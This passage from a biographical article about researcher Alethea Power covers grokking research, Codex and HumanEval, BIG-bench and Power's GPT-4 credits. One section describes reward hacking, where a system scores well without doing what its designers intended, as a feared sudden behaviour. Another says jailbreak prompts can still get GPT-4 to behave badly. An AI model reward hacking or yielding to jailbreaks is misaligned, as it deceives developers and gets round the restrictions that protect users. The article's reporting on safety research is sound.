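A 2024 paper by Neil Mallinar, Mikhail Belkin and others found grokking on modular arithmetic in models other than neural networks, trained without the usual step-by-step adjustment of weights. Explanations that depend on details of neural-network training therefore can't fully account for grokking. The paper also found that neither training nor validation loss could predict when grokking would happen. Belkin coauthored early work on double descent, the pattern that Power and the coauthors had compared with grokking.

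It is less certain how often grokking happens in ordinary training. To produce it with images, Liu and colleagues had to enlarge the starting weights, and Han and colleagues had to penalize flat solutions. Even training on modular addition doesn't always produce it. When Prieto and colleagues represented each number by a random string of 14 binary digits instead of a separate symbol, the training set became harder to memorize, and training and validation accuracy rose together.

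Li, Fan and Zhou make the most direct claim about large language models in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025). They studied pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. They report that different groups of training examples grok at different times, and that the routes examples take through the model become more structured as it moves from memorizing to generalizing.

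This is a looser use of "grokking". Their models went through the data little more than once, whereas the network that Power and coauthors trained went through its training set about 11,000 times before it began to improve on unseen equations. The later paper is evidence that parts of a large model can improve late, but it doesn't show a whole model suddenly generalizing after it has memorized its training set.

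### Early warning of sudden changes

For alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as people intend, the most interesting result was the gradual change before the jump. One concern of Nanda and colleagues was that larger models might suddenly develop harmful behavior. They gave the example of reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. If such changes build up gradually inside a network, researchers might be able to detect them before they affect its behavior.

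The clearest demonstration so far relies on hindsight. Nanda and colleagues took the five frequencies from the finished network and looked for them in earlier versions. Someone watching the training as it happened would not have known which frequencies to look for. The researchers also said that they had no general way to predict when a jump would come, and that their measures applied only to small networks on one task.

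Later attempts to find more general signs have had mixed results. *Grokking Can Be Steered* tested a measure of how much of a network's weight size has no effect on its training outputs. Within one training method, the measure was lower early in runs that later grokked than in runs without weight decay, but no single threshold predicted the outcome across methods. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* reports a statistic of the weights that falls below 2 in at least one layer when generalization collapses. Li, Fan and Zhou's measures of the routes through a language model are closer to practical use because they need no separate test set, but they track general improvement. None of these studies predicted a specific harmful behavior in a large model before it appeared.

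## Codex, BIG-bench, GPT-4 and the public record since

After the grokking poster of May 2021, Power's name appeared on papers from three much larger projects. Codex (2021) was an OpenAI model that wrote computer programs, BIG-bench (2022) was a large collection of tests for language models, and GPT-4 (2023) was OpenAI's most capable model when it came out. Only GPT-4 has a contributor list that shows what kind of work Power did.

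### Codex and the HumanEval test

Codex began as a set of GPT models that OpenAI trained further on code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) describe models with up to 12 billion weights, trained on 159 gigabytes of Python files from the code-sharing site GitHub. A separate version powered GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code to programmers. The team expected a model already trained on English text to end up better at following written instructions than one trained from scratch. It learned faster but ended up no better, possibly because the code dataset was so large.

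To measure progress, the team wrote a test called HumanEval. Each of its 164 problems gives the first line of a Python function and a description of what the function should do. The model writes the rest, and a computer runs the result on an average of 7.7 checks. In one easy problem, the model has to write a function that adds 1 to every number in a list, and Codex got this right in 90% of attempts. In a much harder one, it has to write a function that unscrambles text after another function has rotated its letters in groups of three, and Codex got this right in 0.5% of attempts.

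The team wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already contained solutions to many published programming exercises, which Codex could have memorized. Researchers had often scored generated code by how closely its text matched a reference solution, but two programs can look different and do the same thing, so the team ran the programs instead. When Chen and colleagues tried a standard text-matching score, the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped considerably.

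HumanEval results use a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes every check. Generating exactly k attempts gives erratic estimates, so the team generated n = 200 for each problem, counted the c correct ones, and calculated

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen attempts are wrong. If 20 of the 200 attempts are correct, a single attempt succeeds 10% of the time, but a group of ten contains a correct one about 66% of the time. The team then averaged over all the problems.

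| Model | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved with 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Tabnine (free version of a commercial coding tool) | 2.6% | 7.6% |
| GPT-Neo (2.7 billion weights) | 6.4% | 21.3% |
| GPT-J (6 billion weights) | 11.6% | 27.7% |
| Codex (12 billion weights) | 28.8% | 70.2% |
| Codex-S (Codex trained further on correct standalone functions) | 37.7% | 77.5% |

GPT-3, which had no special training in code, solved none of the problems. The figures for 100 attempts are harder to interpret because they assume that someone can pick out a correct program by running the checks, which a programmer who wants one suggestion usually doesn't have. When the team instead picked the attempt that Codex-S had given the highest average probability per token, that attempt was correct for 44.5% of the problems.

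OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that GPT-4 solved 67.0% of HumanEval problems with one attempt at each. HumanEval has since become too easy to separate the best models, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

OpenAI also used the test to see whether it could predict GPT-4's abilities before training ended. It fitted a curve to the results of smaller models, which had used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The curve assumes that the average of −log(pass rate) shrinks as a power of the amount of computation. The predictions were mostly accurate, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group of problems, and OpenAI left out the 15 hardest. The curve compares different models, whereas grokking happens within a single training run, where the loss gives little warning of a jump. The accuracy of OpenAI's predictions is therefore little evidence about whether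 grokking can be predicted.

### What the Codex author list shows

Power is a coauthor of the Codex paper, listed 22nd of 58. A note marks the first six authors as equal contributors, but the authorship notes and acknowledgements don't describe what anyone else did. OpenAI collected the training data in May 2020, while Power was still a scholar working on GPT-2, so they probably had no part in collecting it. There is no evidence that Power designed HumanEval or trained the model.

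The grokking paper's five authors are all on the Codex paper's author list, with OpenAI as their affiliation. Pamela Mishkin, another 2020 scholar, is also listed. According to OpenAI, Mishkin's scholar project was about adversarial perturbations, changes to an input that make a model fail, and the mentor was Alec Radford, another Codex author. Jerry Tworek, the Codex paper's second author, had mentored a third member of the class, Cathy Yeh. Through the Scholars program, newcomers had direct contact with people who later built Codex, but that doesn't explain how Power came to join the project.

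### The other grokking authors

Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards had worked together at OpenAI before the grokking experiments, researching curiosity in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. They rewarded the system for reaching situations it could not yet predict well, so that it would keep exploring even when the task offered few rewards.

Vedant Misra had moved to Google by January 2022, when the grokking preprint came out. Misra coauthored the research there on Minerva, a language model for solving mathematical and scientific problems. The GPT-4 report compares GPT-4 with Minerva on a set of grade-school mathematics questions, where Minerva scored 58.8% and GPT-4 92.0%. The comparison isn't quite even, since OpenAI had included some of that benchmark's training questions in GPT-4's training data.

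Igor Babuschkin worked at DeepMind on AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II, before joining OpenAI. Babuschkin is the only one of Power's four coauthors on the GPT-4 contributor list, under "Optimization & architecture". In 2023 Babuschkin co-founded xAI with Elon Musk and others, then left in August 2025 to start an investment firm. There is no evidence that the grokking paper inspired the name of xAI's chatbot, Grok.

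### BIG-bench

Hundreds of researchers at many institutions collaborated on BIG-bench to find out what language models could and couldn't do. The name stands for "Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark", after Alan Turing's proposed test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. Contributors sent in more than 200 tasks, many deliberately unusual. *Toward Next-Gen Language Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, mentions tasks such as playing chess, guessing a film from a row of emojis, and taking a role in a mock trial.

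The models attempted each task with few or no examples and no further training on it. The organizers tested several sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 and of Google's PaLM and BIG-G models. They gave the same tasks to human raters, who could search the internet. No model beat the best human rater on any task, though on some tasks the best model beat the average rater. These results are from 2022 and are no guide to current models.

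"Beyond the Imitation Game", the 2022 BIG-bench paper, lists Power among more than 400 authors. Power's name is near the top only because the list is largely alphabetical by first name. Many contributors became authors by submitting a task, so Power may have written one or helped in some other way.

### Two credits on GPT-4

OpenAI divided the people who worked on GPT-4 by type of work and put each list in alphabetical order. Alethea Power appears twice. (Boris Power, who appears several times, is someone else.)

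The first credit is for "Hardware correctness" in the vision part of the project. GPT-4 could take images as well as text, and answer questions about them in text. In one example, it explained the humor in a photograph of a phone with a bulky old monitor cable plugged into it. Christine McLeavey, Power's mentor from the Scholars program, led the vision team.

OpenAI does not define hardware correctness, and it withheld details of GPT-4's hardware because of competition and safety. The work generally involves making sure the processors used for training calculate correctly. Large training runs use thousands of chips. A faulty chip may crash, which is easy to notice, or keep running and return wrong numbers. Wrong numbers are more dangerous because each optimization step starts from the weights left by the last one, so one bad result can affect every later step. Engineers can look for these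 errors by running the same calculation on several chips and comparing the answers.

This work is closer to Power's old job at Facebook, where they automated the repair of failing servers, than to the grokking experiments. Power is one of only four people on the vision list for hardware correctness, and isn't on the separate list of eight for GPT-4's main training.

Some exam results give an idea of what vision added to the finished model. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with and without the ability to see images:

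| Exam | Without images | With images |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (out of 400) | 298 | 298 |
| Graduate Record Examination, quantitative (out of 170) | 157 | 163 |
| AMC 12, a high-school mathematics contest (out of 150) | 48 | 60 |
| AMC 10, for younger students (out of 150) | 36 | 30 |

Vision made no difference on the bar exam. In mathematics, scores were higher with vision on two exams and lower on the third. The contests had so few questions that the differences there could easily be due to chance.

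Power is also credited as one of about 60 "OpenAI adversarial testers", who try to make a model do things it shouldn't so that its developer can find weaknesses before the public does. OpenAI reported that its training had made it harder to get GPT-4 to behave badly, but that people could still do so with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions. Mishkin was on the same list and led evaluations of GPT-4's economic impact and people's overreliance on it.

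This is the closest to AI safety, in the usual sense, of all the work credited to Power. But the list doesn't show what Power tested, how long they spent or what they found. Some testers had other main jobs, such as engineering or product work, so the credit doesn't mean Power had moved into safety research.

### Power's role and public statements since

The GPT-4 report, published in March 2023, is the latest OpenAI publication known to credit Power. It came out six months after Power spoke at OpenAI's Girl Geek Dinner as a member of technical staff. The report is only indirect evidence of where Power worked in March 2023, since it credits people for earlier work.

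Power's current job is unconfirmed. LLMpeople, an unsigned online directory of AI researchers, still lists Power as a research scientist at OpenAI in an entry last reviewed on April 2, 2026, but the entry is weak evidence. The only research publication it connects with Power is the GPT-4 report, so the affiliation may come from there. It also cites Power's personal website as mentioning earlier PhD work at Georgia Tech. Power's 2020 résumé lists no degree from there, and in the same year Power wrote that they didn't have a PhD. Power may have started a doctorate without finishing it, or begun one later, or the entry may combine details about two people.

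Power does not seem to have given any public talks or interviews since the 2022 dinner. They also do not seem to have published a view on AI risk or AI regulation. The closest they came was arguing for interpretability research in the 2020 grammar project.

The Codex and GPT-4 papers discuss possible harms, including security problems and effects on jobs. Both papers have so many contributors that those passages can't be taken as Power's personal opinions, and OpenAI asks readers to cite the GPT-4 report under the company's name.

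In *Pacing the Frontier*, a 2026 public statement on AI risk, 1,171 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. Several signers had worked on the same projects as Power, including Jared Kaplan, one of six lead authors on the Codex paper, and Jakub Pachocki, who led GPT-4's pretraining and is now OpenAI's chief scientist. It is not known whether Power signed.
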